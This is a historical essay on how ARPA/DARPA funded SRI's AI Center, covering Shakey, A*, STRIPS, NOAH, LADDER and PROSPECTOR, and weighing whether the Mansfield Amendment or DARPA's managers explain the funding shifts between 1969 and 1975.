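# SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center, DARPA funding and the Mansfield Amendment

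## How ARPA came to pay for Shakey

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, built and improved between 1966 and 1972. It was the first mobile robot that could perceive its surroundings, plan a task and carry out the plan. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), an arm of the US Defense Department, paid for the work. In 1972 the agency took the name DARPA and declined to pay for a follow-on project. Many histories attribute the end of its support for robots at SRI to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, a law that limited Defense Department research money to work tied to a specific military function. Other possible causes are the agency's managers and the state of the research.

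### An institute that lived on contracts

Stanford University's trustees founded SRI in 1946 at the request of a group of West Coast industrialists. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford Research Institute Records* describes it as "an applied research center for industry and government." SRI was a separate non-profit corporation with its own staff, which numbered about 2,400 by 1964, but the university's trustees elected its board.

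SRI had no endowment, and INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* lists keeping revenue steady as one of the institute's lasting difficulties. Its main income came from contract research, which it did for paying clients under agreed statements of work. SRI researchers worked on what a client had agreed to pay for, reported when the client required it, and needed another client when the contract ended, whereas a professor with a grant usually chooses the problem and keeps a university post when the grant runs out. For the robot, SRI asked for a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the client covers the actual costs and adds a fee set in advance. These terms suit research because its costs are hard to predict, but they leave a group with little money between sponsors.

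Some of the clients were military. Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank* lists counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia, chemical and bacteriological warfare and anti-ballistic-missile systems among the subjects of SRI's work. During the Vietnam War, Stanford students protested the university's tie to such research. In October 1968 the university's president appointed a committee of five faculty members, five students and two presidential appointees to examine the relationship, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records*. The committee split, and several members wrote separate statements. SRI became independent in 1970 and took the name SRI International in 1977. The robot project continued through the separation because SRI held its contracts in its own name.

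### How IPTO chose whom to fund

ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which handled the agency's computer research, opened in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist of hearing. Licklider expected computers to matter greatly in defense, especially where people and machines worked together. According to Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he believed that a few researchers should have enough money for big AI projects: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie, Marvin Minsky at MIT and John McCarthy at Stanford.

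Accounts differ on how easily the money came. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Nilsson quotes, called ARPA funding for McCarthy "virtually automatic." McCarthy remembered sending in a proposal, meeting some hesitation because he and Licklider knew each other well, and then getting "a small contract," which supported six people from June 1963. Neither account has McCarthy competing for the money or being required to deliver a weapon. By Licklider's account, AI did not have its own line in ARPA's budget until 1968, so IPTO's director probably had little need to defend it as a separate program for most of the decade.

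SRI later became one of ARPA's "centers of excellence" in computer science, along with MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, but its researchers had a harder time joining that group than those at the other three.

### From learning machines to an "automaton"

The group that became SRI's AI Center began in the Applied Physics Laboratory under Charles Rosen, an engineer who came from General Electric in 1957. The group built learning machines, which were electronic networks with adjustable connections that people trained on examples to sort patterns. The Navy, the Air Force and the Army Signal Corps paid for this work. In an old proposal that SRI (2021) has put online, the group described the aim of one Air Force contract as "a calculus of networks of adaptive elements," meaning a general theory of what such machines could learn. This was basic research, though the client was a military laboratory, the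 Rome Air Development Center (RADC) in New York State.

In 1963 Rosen wrote a memo proposing a mobile "automaton" that would join the pattern recognition of these networks to the reasoning programs being developed at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. Rosen and Nils Nilsson, who headed the Learning Machine Group, began making trips to the Pentagon, where they talked with ARPA and with Ruth Davis of the office of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversaw all Defense Department research. They also hired Minsky as a consultant for two weeks in August 1964.

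The first proposal went to Davis's office on 29 April 1964. *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* (Nilsson, 1964) offered three years of theory and experiment, followed by two phases of unknown length to select an application and build a prototype. The machine would consist of a "cognitor," which broke a goal into sub-goals, and an "actor," which chose the movements to reach each one. Both would learn from experience, using hardware much like the group's existing machine, MINOS II. For a demonstration, the proposal suggested a vehicle that would find a ball and kick it through an opening in a wall. In a second version, with "a more realistic flavor," the vehicle would leave its base, find an object and send back some fact about it, such as its height.

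In November 1964 Ivan Sutherland, Licklider's successor at IPTO, issued a work statement setting out what ARPA wanted from an automaton program. The statement came seven months after SRI's first offer, and after the researchers had spent some time building interest at the Pentagon. Sutherland's departure from ARPA then complicated matters, and SRI went through several more drafts.

Those drafts explain why sources disagree about the date of the proposal. DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* puts it in 1964, which fits the April document. Peter Hart, who joined the group during the project, gives January 1965 in *Shakey*, a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017). The formal proposal is dated 22 December 1965, according to the history site Cyberneticzoo, whose page *1967* transcribes its opening and mentions earlier drafts from January. Its introduction describes it as a response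 to an RADC request of 14 December. Eight days is very little time for a plan of this size, so the request seems to have been a formality for a project that both sides had already agreed on. Work started on 17 March 1966, with RADC administering the contract for ARPA.

Nilsson calls the ARPA contract "rather large (for the time)" but gives no sum, and no dollar figure for it has come to light. The 1964 proposal lists 285 man-months of labor over three years, or about eight professionals working full time. ARPA may not have funded exactly that amount, but it suggests a project somewhat bigger than McCarthy's first six-person contract, with computers and a vehicle in addition. Later money also came by other routes. *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970) credits both ARPA and NASA, under a NASA contract.

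### Reconnaissance robot or test bed?

The December 1965 proposal, "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance," had the long-range goal of developing, some time between 1970 and 1980, a machine capable of "gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment." The Computer History Museum, which exhibits Shakey, also tells visitors that the Defense Department paid for the robot to provide technology for the military.

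In the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, Hart mentions the "reconnaissance applications" but says Rosen's real inspiration was the idea of an experimental test bed. The group wanted to combine reasoning, planning, learning, vision and language in one system for the first time, and a robot that had to act in a real room would force the parts to work together.

A comparison of the two proposals supports Hart. In April 1964 SRI proposed machines that would perform "tasks" then thought to require human intelligence. The summary of December 1965 repeats that sentence almost word for word, with "reconnaissance missions" in place of "tasks." Much of the rest is also the same. The main technical change is that the central element is now a fast computer controlling a simple vehicle, rather than the learning machines, and this has no obvious connection with reconnaissance.

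The military purpose was more than a pretense, however. In 1964, before ARPA had issued its work statement, Nilsson had already listed submarine patrol vessels and tank-like vehicles for gathering information among the possible uses. The proposal postponed these uses. It called the form of the experiment "not crucially important" so long as it exposed the key problems, and it aimed to keep the early research free of the engineering that a usable system would need. ARPA was therefore paying for basic research with a military application promised for later, which depended on managers who were willing to wait.

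### What the robot's needs produced

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a laser range finder and whisker-like bump detectors. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. It was named for the way it shook when it stopped abruptly. Nearly all of its reasoning ran on a separate computer that communicated with it by radio. The researchers finished a first version late in 1969 and a second, with almost entirely new software, by the end of 1971. They kept its surroundings as simple as they could, with a few rooms, low walls, dark baseboards, and large blocks painted so that both the camera and the range finder could detect them.

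Getting across a room full of obstacles was one of the first problems. The programs marked points near the corners of the obstacles and worked out which points a straight, clear path connected. That turned navigation into a search for the shortest route through a network of points. Existing methods could find it, but they wasted effort on large networks. Nilsson suggested judging each point by its straight-line distance from the goal. Bertram Raphael, who was then directing the work, proposed adding the distance already traveled, which gives every point *n* a score:

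*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

Here *g(n)* is the length of the path from the start to *n*, and *h(n)* is the estimated distance from *n* to the goal. The search always continues from the point with the lowest score. Hart saw that if *h(n)* never exceeds the true remaining distance, the method must find a shortest path. The straight-line distance meets that condition, since no route can be shorter. The three men proved this and named the method A\* (pronounced "A star"). They also showed that it examines no more points than any other method that has the same guarantee and no better estimates. The most prestigious journals rejected the paper before an engineering journal published it in 1968. Programs for driving directions and computer games still use A\* and its variants.

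Longer tasks needed a planner. The group first tried QA3, a program that proved logical statements, and used it to prove that some series of actions would reach the goal. But QA3 needed explicit statements about everything an action left unchanged. If Shakey pushed one box, the program had to deduce that all the other boxes had stayed where they were. AI researchers call this the frame problem, and it limited QA3 to plans of two or three steps.

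Nilsson and Richard Fikes got around it with STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which Fikes finished programming by about 1970. STRIPS assumes that nothing changes unless an action's description specifies a change. Each description has three parts: a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For a move from place 1 to place 2, the precondition is that the robot is at place 1. The program deletes that fact, adds the fact that the robot is at place 2 and keeps everything else. To make a plan, STRIPS looks for actions whose added facts help satisfy the goal, treats their preconditions as new goals, and works backward until it reaches the present situation. It could produce a plan of about six steps in around two minutes.

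In one experiment, a researcher typed a command in English telling Shakey to block a certain door with a certain box. A language program turned the command into a logical condition for STRIPS to satisfy, and STRIPS planned for the robot to go to the room with the box and then push the box to the door. Before the robot set off, the system stored the plan in a general form, with variables in place of the particular rooms and objects. When the robot met an obstacle that the researchers had arranged, the program supervising the plan found another version of the stored plan with a different route, and the robot carried on.

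Vision took more work than anyone had planned. The group meant to borrow existing techniques, but, as Hart recalls in Kuipers and colleagues, there was very little to borrow. One result was a better way to find straight lines in an image. Paul Hough had patented a method in which every bright point votes for all the lines that could pass through it, and the lines with the most votes win. Hough described a line by its slope, which becomes infinite when the line is vertical. Hart and Richard Duda described it by an angle θ and a distance ρ from the origin:

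*x cos θ + y sin θ = ρ*

Both numbers stay finite for every line in the picture, and researchers have used this form ever since.

These general methods outlasted the robot, but Shakey was much less useful as a step toward reconnaissance. It could still mistake shadows and reflections for obstacles, even in rooms the researchers had painted to help it. In one report, the researchers admitted that robots of this kind worked in "a dull sort of place" where nothing else moved, and could not take on a second problem before finishing the first. Life magazine described Shakey differently in November 1970, when the reporter Brad Darrach called it "the first electronic person" and wrote that it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, later guessed that Shakey had probably traveled less than a kilometer in total. By 1971 the researchers had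 most of the test bed they had wanted, but a machine that could scout hostile ground was still a long way off.

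## How the AI Center's work was redirected after 1972

The researchers at SRI expected Shakey to have a successor. Earl Sacerdoti, a Stanford graduate student in the group, was developing planning methods that he hoped to try on the new robot, and others had new ideas about vision. In 1972 DARPA declined to fund a successor, and the robot project ended. Nilsson recalls that he and his colleagues were "quite disappointed," because the work had built up "a great deal of momentum and enthusiasm."

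DARPA had refused to fund a robot but continued to support the group. SRI's *Equipment for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), states that DARPA's contract for "Artificial Intelligence--Research and Applications" was still supporting staff in September 1973. SRI had filed an annual report under that contract in December 1972. The researchers needed a subject that DARPA would accept and that would let them continue the same research.

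### A person in place of the robot

The AI Center chose to work on equipment repair. Maintenance and training cost the armed forces a great deal and took up the time of scarce experts, and SRI argued that better manuals would not solve the problem. It proposed a Computer-Based Consultant that would tell an apprentice how to take a machine apart and put it back together. The apprentice would ask questions aloud, using a small fixed vocabulary, and the computer would answer in speech. A camera would follow the work, and a laser pointer would show the apprentice where to find a part. The project's first machine was a half-horsepower air compressor from Sears.

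Nilsson, Agin and colleagues (1974) set out a five-year project to build such a system in *Plan for a Computer-Based Consultant System*. A progress report by Hart, Fikes and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, schedules the final demonstration for 1978. SRI's catalog dates this report to 1972, but its contents are later. The report divides the research into modeling, planning, machine vision, communication in natural language, and the integration of all these in one system, all of which Shakey had also needed. Nilsson calls the consultant "pretty much a continuation" of the Shakey research, except that a human carried out the plans.

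### How NOAH planned a repair

Sacerdoti developed the planning methods. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, described every action at the same level of detail, so planning a long task required searching through a great many combinations. Sacerdoti first wrote ABSTRIPS, which ran STRIPS several times. The first run considered only the most important preconditions, and later runs added the rest. For his doctorate he wrote NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), which arranged the actions themselves in several levels. Each high-level action included instructions for expanding it into more detailed ones. NOAH could also leave two steps unordered until the details gave a reason to order them. It could then interleave their smaller parts, which often made the plan more efficient.

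In one demonstration, project member Georgia Sutherland played the apprentice and reassembled a partly dismantled compressor. The computer told her to assemble it, and she asked how. NOAH then made a plan whose top level began with installing the pump and then the pump brace. When the computer told her to install the pump, she answered "OK," meaning that she knew how, and the program moved on. When it told her to install the pump brace, she asked how. NOAH had expanded that action into two smaller ones, so the computer told her to connect the brace to the pump and, after another "OK," to connect it to the belt-housing frame.

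A more experienced apprentice would have heard only the top level of the plan. The program could also use the same network of steps to give reasons for its instructions. If Sutherland had asked why she should connect the brace to the pump, it could have answered that this was part of installing the brace, or that she had to do it before the next step.

Work on the consultant therefore continued and extended the planning research, but it did less for the research on perception and action. At this stage the program relied on Sutherland to report that she had finished a step, and did not use its camera to check.

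### The end of the consultant

DARPA asked the SRI group to work on military equipment instead of an air compressor, which had no obvious military importance. The researchers planned a system to diagnose faults in a jeep engine and advise on repairs. The agency also wanted closer reporting. In March 1975 Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO, asked Nilsson for a PERT chart, a diagram of a project's steps and their order, so that he could mark the finished steps in red.

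Licklider saw a demonstration of the consultant at SRI on 23 April 1975 and later remembered it as "pretty impressive." But Colonel David Russell, a new program manager at IPTO who had visited a few days earlier, was skeptical. In an e-mail to Licklider that Nilsson reproduces, Russell described a plan to spend $2.2 million over three years on an experimental jeep consultant and doubted that anyone could justify it as something the military would use soon. He suggested ending the program after the air-compressor phase and either moving SRI to "more Defense oriented applications" or passing its work to NSF. He conceded that this was "heresy" and that he might have misunderstood the program.

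Russell replaced Licklider as director later that year and ended the project, about three years before its planned final demonstration. As Russell had suggested, DARPA then moved its support at SRI to databases and photographs, and NSF paid for part of the consultant's language research to continue.

That part began as an attempt to build a talking repair manual and became TDUS (Task Dialog Understanding System), which guided an apprentice through typed conversation and used NOAH's plan to work out what people meant. Suppose one person asks, "Why did John take the pump apart?" and another answers, "He did it to fix it." The first "it" refers to taking the pump apart and the second to the pump. Barbara Grosz and her colleagues did basic research on language, using the structure of the task and the way a speaker's attention moves through it to help settle such references.

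### Speech, photographs and ships

Besides the consultant, SRI worked on ARPA's large speech program, which had started while Shakey was still running. In 1970 Larry Roberts, then head of IPTO, wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech over a telephone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, by 1973. A study group that included John Munson of SRI recommended an easier goal: a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a good microphone, a restricted grammar, an error rate below 10 percent and a deadline of 1976. ARPA began the program in October 1971 with about $3 million a year for five years, divided among five main contractors and several supporting groups.

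SRI worked with the System Development Corporation (SDC), which was to turn the sound into likely speech elements while SRI worked out the grammar and meaning. SDC had trouble getting enough access to a computer, and nobody ever formally tested the combined system, so SRI had no final result after years of work on its half. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY met the program's goals, understanding over 95 percent of 100 test sentences from five speakers, though it took more than a minute to process each second of speech. DARPA still turned down a proposed follow-on program.

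Vision research lasted longer because the agency had a use for it. Intelligence analysts spent hours searching aerial photographs for roads, bridges and military equipment. At a DARPA meeting in 1974, SRI's Jay Martin Tenenbaum suggested calling a new program "image understanding," to match the speech program. In March 1975, Licklider told researchers that they would have to demonstrate a solution to an important Defense Department problem after five years. The program began in 1976 with SRI as one of its laboratories, and by 1979 it also included mapmaking.

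Despite these demands, the program supported some general research. Tenenbaum and Harry Barrow, also at SRI, worked on what they called intrinsic images. The brightness of a point in a photograph depends on factors including the light falling on the surface, the surface's reflectance and the angle at which it faces the camera. Barrow and Tenenbaum wanted to recover these as separate maps of the scene. Such a method could help a robot in an office as much as it could help with aerial photographs.

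The Center responded most directly to the demand for military usefulness with LADDER, a system that let people ask questions in English about naval ships. Commanders needed information from several databases, each organized differently, and few of them could write a database query. Russell, who had ended the consultant project, and Floyd Hollister, another program officer, persuaded DARPA's management that the technology was ready for this use.

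LADDER worked in two main stages. First, its language component, LIFER, a program by Gary Hendrix of SRI, matched a question against patterns with blanks in them. In one of Nilsson's examples, "What is the ATTRIBUTE of PERSON," the first blank accepts words such as "age" or "height" and the second accepts names. "What is the height of Susan" fits the pattern, and the words in the blanks are enough to build a query. For the Navy, the blanks could cover ships and their sizes, types or locations. LIFER wrote its query as if all the data were in one simple database, and a second program, IDA, converted the query into a series of efficient requests to the real databases. The system could also correct misspellings and use the previous question to complete a fragmentary one.

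These patterns avoided much of the difficulty of English. A pattern for asking about ships had the concepts of that subject built in, so the program did not need a full grammar. Each new subject needed new patterns, but LIFER made them easy for a non-specialist to write. LADDER analyzed language less deeply than TDUS but was much closer to something people could use.

### Finding other sponsors

The Center depended on contracts and could not wait for DARPA to change its mind, so it had started looking for other funders well before the consultant project ended. In its 1973 proposal, SRI asked NSF for much of what DARPA had refused the year before. The proposal described a battery-powered cart, derived from an electric wheelchair, with a television camera, a small onboard computer and an arm that could lift about three pounds. SRI estimated that the work would require about $50,000 in equipment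 and 30 months of labor over two years. It offered to document everything so that other laboratories could build copies.

Nilsson attached a research plan in which the robot would work in the Center's own offices. It would start by picking up a book and progress to finding a particular person and delivering the mail, and he thought it might do all this after about two years. He justified the tasks as a way to force progress on perception, planning and everyday knowledge, the old argument for Shakey as a test bed, and did not claim that anyone needed an office helper. The plan still depended on equipment from another sponsor. The government owned the Center's main computer and had supplied it for a major AI program, so SRI expected to need permission to use it for NSF.

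The Center already had other funding for robot research. Nilsson wrote a report on robot planning for the Office of Naval Research in April 1973. NSF was also paying the Center to research factory automation, including how machines could inspect parts, handle materials and assemble products. Burtis Meyer, the engineer SRI named to lead the new robot project, was spending 40 percent of his time on the NSF grant and 20 percent on the ARPA contract. Companies later helped fund the work as industrial affiliates. Factory robots suited these sponsors better than Shakey would have, because they worked in one place on known objects and a manufacturer could estimate what they would save.

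The AI Center did not always find sponsors. After Stanford's MYCIN program showed that a computer could recommend treatments for infections by applying rules from medical experts, some SRI researchers looked for uses of this approach outside medicine. They proposed a system to help farmers control insects with less pesticide. Scientists at the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency showed interest, but no one funded the proposals.

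Peter Hart and Richard Duda had more success with PROSPECTOR, a program that advised geologists on whether a site was likely to contain a mineral deposit. The US Geological Survey funded it, and Nilsson joined the project after DARPA had decided to end the consultant project. One of the program's rules was "Rocks with crystal-shaped cavities suggest the presence of sulfides." Another treated barite lying over sulfides as a sign of a massive sulfide deposit, so the program could use an observation about cavities to help reach a conclusion about ore.

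Geologists are seldom certain of such things, so the expert attached two numbers to each rule. One told the program how much to multiply the odds of the conclusion if the evidence was present, and the other how much to reduce them if it was absent. In the first case, the calculation is:

*O(H | E) = λ × O(H)*

Here *O(H)* is the odds of conclusion *H* before the geologist finds evidence *E*, *O(H | E)* is the odds afterward, and *λ* is the expert's first number. In an invented example, if the odds of a deposit are 1 to 100 and *λ* is 20, the evidence raises the odds to 1 to 5, and the probability from about 1 percent to about 17 percent. The program also calculated which further piece of information would change the result most, and prompted the geologist for it. Its method gave valid probabilities only when the rules fitted together in certain ways, but it had a sounder mathematical basis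 than MYCIN's improvised "certainty factors."

PROSPECTOR's best-known success came at Mount Tolman in Washington State, where a mining company had already drilled more than 200 holes in one region and found molybdenum. Using maps from that earlier exploration, PROSPECTOR predicted which areas were favorable and which were barren, and later drilling closely matched its predictions. The drilling also confirmed a large area of ore-grade rock that nobody had known about. The minerals industry was then in a slump and the area was not worth mining, so Duda, Hart and their colleague René Reboh described the success as "scientific rather than economic."

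### What SRI lost and gained

The AI Center grew from over a dozen staff in the late 1960s to over 40 by 1976, roughly tripling in size by the year after DARPA ended the consultant project. It had over 50 staff around 1979. Staff numbers don't measure budgets or how much freedom each researcher had, but a group that grew this much was not running out of money. Sponsors instead narrowed its choice of problems and were less willing to wait for results.

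The shift to applied work could seriously damage the Center's research. Shakey had been built to make planning, vision and action work together in one machine. The consultant project relied on a human apprentice to see the parts, handle them and notice when something did not fit, so it could avoid some of the hardest problems in robotics. After that project ended, the Center's researchers worked on photographs, databases and minerals for different clients, few of whom had a reason to pay for combining planning, vision and action again. Nilsson lists basic research on robots among the work that suffered when DARPA turned to applications. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) similarly concludes that SRI's results in planning and vision endured, but that the funder's changed expectations exposed the program to substantial criticism.

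Language research suffered too. The speech project ended without a test of the whole system, and DARPA shifted its funding from research on general conversation to research on answering questions about ships. The Center also lost good people, including Rosen, who had started the group, and Sacerdoti, who had written NOAH. In 1978 the two founded a company to sell vision systems for robots. Their company suggests that the Center's industrial work had commercial value, so not every departure was simply a result of lost research money.

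The pressure arguably helped the Center. The repair project gave NOAH a practical task, Hendrix could design his language program for real users of the Navy's databases, and the Geological Survey received a working system for evaluating mineral sites. Having more sponsors also helped. One agency's decision had been enough to end the group's main project in 1972, but when the same agency ended the consultant project in 1975, NSF funding kept the dialogue research going and the Geological Survey supported several of the researchers.

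It is harder to show that the pressure caused the growth. Interest in applied AI was rising across the country, and Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for the field. PROSPECTOR's basic idea came from MYCIN, and the Center might have pursued it even with a generous DARPA contract. The losses were uneven. Vision research continued under the image understanding program, and dialogue research under NSF. Mobile robot research suffered most, because factories had little use for a robot that moved between rooms and DARPA had declined to pay for another one.

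## Did the Mansfield Amendment cause the squeeze?

The Mansfield Amendment gave ARPA's managers more paperwork and another reason to favor military applications. But it is a weak explanation for the refusal of a second robot in 1972, because ARPA had dropped no projects in the review that followed the law, and Congress had since loosened the test. The demands of ARPA's own managers match the timing of the refusal better.

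### What the law required

The amendment is named after Mike Mansfield, then the Democratic leader in the Senate. It is Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which authorized defense spending for fiscal year 1970 and became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the Defense Department from using that money for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." The restriction applied only to funds the act authorized.

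Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment during the Vietnam War. The National Research Council links it to public concern about the "military-industrial complex" and about the military's dominance of academic science.

A year later Congress rewrote the test. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, which took effect on 7 October 1970, required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation," as judged by the Secretary of Defense. The new section covered more funding, including money from "this or any other Act," but almost any computer research could meet its test. In the next section, Congress called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share going through NSF. Congress apparently wanted the research to continue, with a civilian agency paying for more of it.

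The strict wording had therefore been out of date for more than a year when DARPA turned down Shakey's successor. Some histories obscure this by giving the wrong year for the law. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, dates it to 1973. If that were right, the amendment could not have influenced a decision made in 1972.

### How the Pentagon applied it

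In December 1969 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a review of all research. Project managers had to explain in writing how their work related to a military function, and the services and agencies were to end any project that didn't. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to check the results. The GAO published its report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, in June 1970.

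The review covered about 6,600 basic research projects. The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of them, or 6.5 percent. Of these, 220 involved money for fiscal year 1970, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the department's basic research funds that year. The services canceled only $2.2 million in planned spending, because the rest had gone to projects they had already funded or to work in their own laboratories. The GAO warned that one year's figures understated the loss. For example, 72 of the Air Force projects received $3.9 million that year but had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have continued.

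Reviewers mostly rejected work that a civilian agency could do or that was far from any use. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay, partly because most of its personnel served only briefly. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and a study of the habits of whistling swans, which was meant to prevent collisions with aircraft.

Nobody had told the reviewers what "direct and apparent" meant, so their decisions varied widely. Of 200 Navy projects in general physics, the first two levels of reviewers rejected five, and the final number of rejections was 47. Officials told the GAO that nearly any project could seem relevant if someone used "the proper phrases."

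ARPA passed all 403 of its projects. It required each to have at least one possible military application but did not ask managers to name a specific military function. The GAO thought this test was too lenient. It questioned several projects in the behavioral sciences, including a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, which it thought might belong at NSF. The auditors did not discuss Shakey, but SRI had already promised reconnaissance in its proposal for the robot, so the project would have had little trouble passing ARPA's test.

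### Paperwork without cancellations

The law could still have mattered if it changed what managers chose to fund next. The National Research Council argues that it did, quickly reducing some of the military's support for basic research and often pushing that support toward applications. Larry Roberts, who became director of IPTO in 1969, and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate use to the military. A manager in that position might avoid proposals that are hard to defend, which a count of canceled projects would not show.

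Roberts's recollection, which Nilsson (2010) quotes, partly supports this. He remembered "considerable paperwork" and having to increase the share of development work relative to research so that he could defend the mix. But he did not think he had dropped any project because of the law. "We could always find a way to defend computer science," he wrote. Cordell Green, who defended the AI budget under Roberts, said the job "wasn't terribly difficult." The Defense Department was a huge information-processing organization, so he could argue that all sorts of computer science would be useful to it.

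In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum described the same process from a researcher's perspective. At first, he and his colleagues tried to write the military justifications themselves, although what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble." ARPA's staff found the results silly and began attaching their own statements to the proposals. The researchers never saw these statements, but students later obtained some through the Freedom of Information Act and confronted John McCarthy with descriptions of his research that he had never heard.

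These men had reasons to remember events as they did. Roberts and Green could take credit for protecting the field, and Green had studied AI at Stanford and went back there after leaving ARPA. But the GAO's auditors, who had no such interest and disapproved of ARPA's leniency, also reported at the time that ARPA had disqualified nothing.

Roberts's claim is also limited to dropped projects, and a manager could honestly say that refusing SRI a second robot was not dropping a project. Feigenbaum's judgment gives some support to both sides. He called ARPA before the amendment "Eden" and said its bureaucracy began with the law, but he called the law "only one tiny little nail," with many more to follow.

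### What had changed by 1972

ARPA had begun turning toward military uses before Congress acted. Its director told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and tried to orient the work strongly toward defense. In testimony quoted by the GAO, he said the amendment "reiterated" the agency's existing criteria and mainly required it to put each project's relevance in writing. He was testifying about the next year's defense authorization, so he had good reason to present ARPA as already doing what Congress wanted. Still, from January 1970, ARPA's managers had to explain in writing the military purpose of every new or extended project, which would probably have included a second robot.

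Roberts's changes to the budget added to the scrutiny. He turned AI into a formal program with its own subprograms and budget line. The National Research Council associates this with his promotion in 1969, while Licklider dates the budget line to 1968. A named program was easier to sell to Congress, but managers also had to account for it to Congress, the administration and the Defense Department. They asked researchers for more interim reports and more tangible results. These changes came early enough to affect the 1972 decision, but they do not explain why DARPA refused to fund a robot while it kept paying for other AI research.

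Participants did not always separate these pressures. In an interview quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, IPTO administrator Alan Blue recalled that the office's objective had changed and that "the political and budget climate changed."

Stephen Lukasik directed ARPA in 1972. In a 2007 interview, *DARPA Director Steven Lukasik*, he gave his official term as April 1971 to December 1974 and said he had effectively been running the agency for a year before that. Licklider described him as "neither for nor against AI" but convinced that good proposals needed milestones and that more milestones were better.

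Feigenbaum remembered that around 1970 or 1971 Lukasik asked, "What has AI done for me lately?" Researchers answered with a long document, which Feigenbaum assembled with Steve Crocker, Green's successor at ARPA. By Feigenbaum's account, Lukasik was persuaded by DENDRAL, a Stanford program that identified molecules from mass spectrometry data as well as expert chemists could. At a meeting that Feigenbaum thought took place in 1972, Lukasik drew a curve for a normal ARPA project, which fell to zero after five years, and then a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment.

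DENDRAL was Feigenbaum's own project, and he admitted that this was "a very Stanford-centered view of events." But if he had the year right, the director promised AI long-term support at about the time his agency refused SRI another robot. That suggests the agency objected to robots, or to what SRI had achieved with one, more than to AI or basic research in general. Shakey could push blocks around a few specially prepared rooms, whereas DENDRAL could do part of a chemist's job.

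Nilsson gave a similar explanation in a 1989 interview quoted in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012). He thought DARPA and the military saw robots as too far off, perhaps useful on a battlefield in 2030, when the agency had problems to solve in the current decade. He thought they also found robots "a little too scary" to support, especially when officials had to tell members of Congress what they were building. Nilsson saw a contradiction in being frightened of something so distant.

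Nilsson's second point is the best link between SRI's loss and the politics behind the amendment, because an agency that has to explain its projects to Congress may well avoid alarming ones. But he was describing other people's motives many years later. He also recalled the sponsors asking for command-and-control applications (tools to help commanders direct their forces), a request that sounds more like 1975. Skinner dates the end of Shakey's funding to 1974 or 1975, and may have combined the loss of the robot with the later loss of the Computer-Based Consultant.

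### Lighthill and Heilmeier

Two other events often used to explain the squeeze happened too late to have affected Shakey. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported practical work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence to unite them, and he was especially critical of robotics. According to Haigh, the survey was meant to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

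According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department responded to the Lighthill report by setting up a panel, known as the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel included some leading AI researchers but raised several of the same questions as Lighthill, and its work helped inform George Heilmeier, then a research official in the department. In the council's account, the two reports led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to the subject.

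They cannot have caused DARPA's 1972 decision, but they may have discouraged the agency from returning to robots and influenced what Heilmeier did later. Even this is uncertain, because the evidence is a history written long afterward, not the panel's papers or Heilmeier's own explanation. DARPA also kept funding the consultant for about two years after Lighthill's report.

Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975. Feigenbaum remembered the "Heilmeier years" as 1973 to 1975, possibly because Heilmeier had held an earlier job in the Defense Department, but Lukasik was director until the end of 1974. Heilmeier had headed the group at the electronics company RCA that invented the first liquid crystal display, and Licklider wrote that Heilmeier wanted to understand AI the way he understood those displays. He asked IPTO for a "roadmap" that would list past accomplishments, identify military problems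 that existing technology could solve, and set milestones.

Licklider warned leading researchers about the new policy in an e-mail on 2 April 1975. According to the excerpts in Nilsson, the agency now wanted research on specific military problems, with a military "buyer" ready to take over each idea as soon as it was well formulated. Licklider was worried, but he conceded that it was natural for Heilmeier, as a new director, to ask what national defense had gained from the more than $50 million the agency had spent on basic research in over ten years.

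Heilmeier suggested that IPTO work on using computers to read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech, or help with sonar. He also wanted a solution to the department's "software problem" and a real contribution to command and control. Licklider's own list included a system to guide poorly trained maintenance workers through repairs. This was SRI's consultant, which Heilmeier's list did not include.

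The explanation fits closely here. Within months of Heilmeier's arrival, DARPA ended the consultant project and moved its support to databases and aerial photographs, both of which could count as command and control. Licklider sympathized with the researchers, so his account may be harsh on Heilmeier, but he wrote it while the decisions were being made. Heilmeier rejected further work on speech because he thought it was still basic research and that an agency such as NSF should support it, so he was not simply hostile to basic research. His position was close to what Congress had asked for in 1970.

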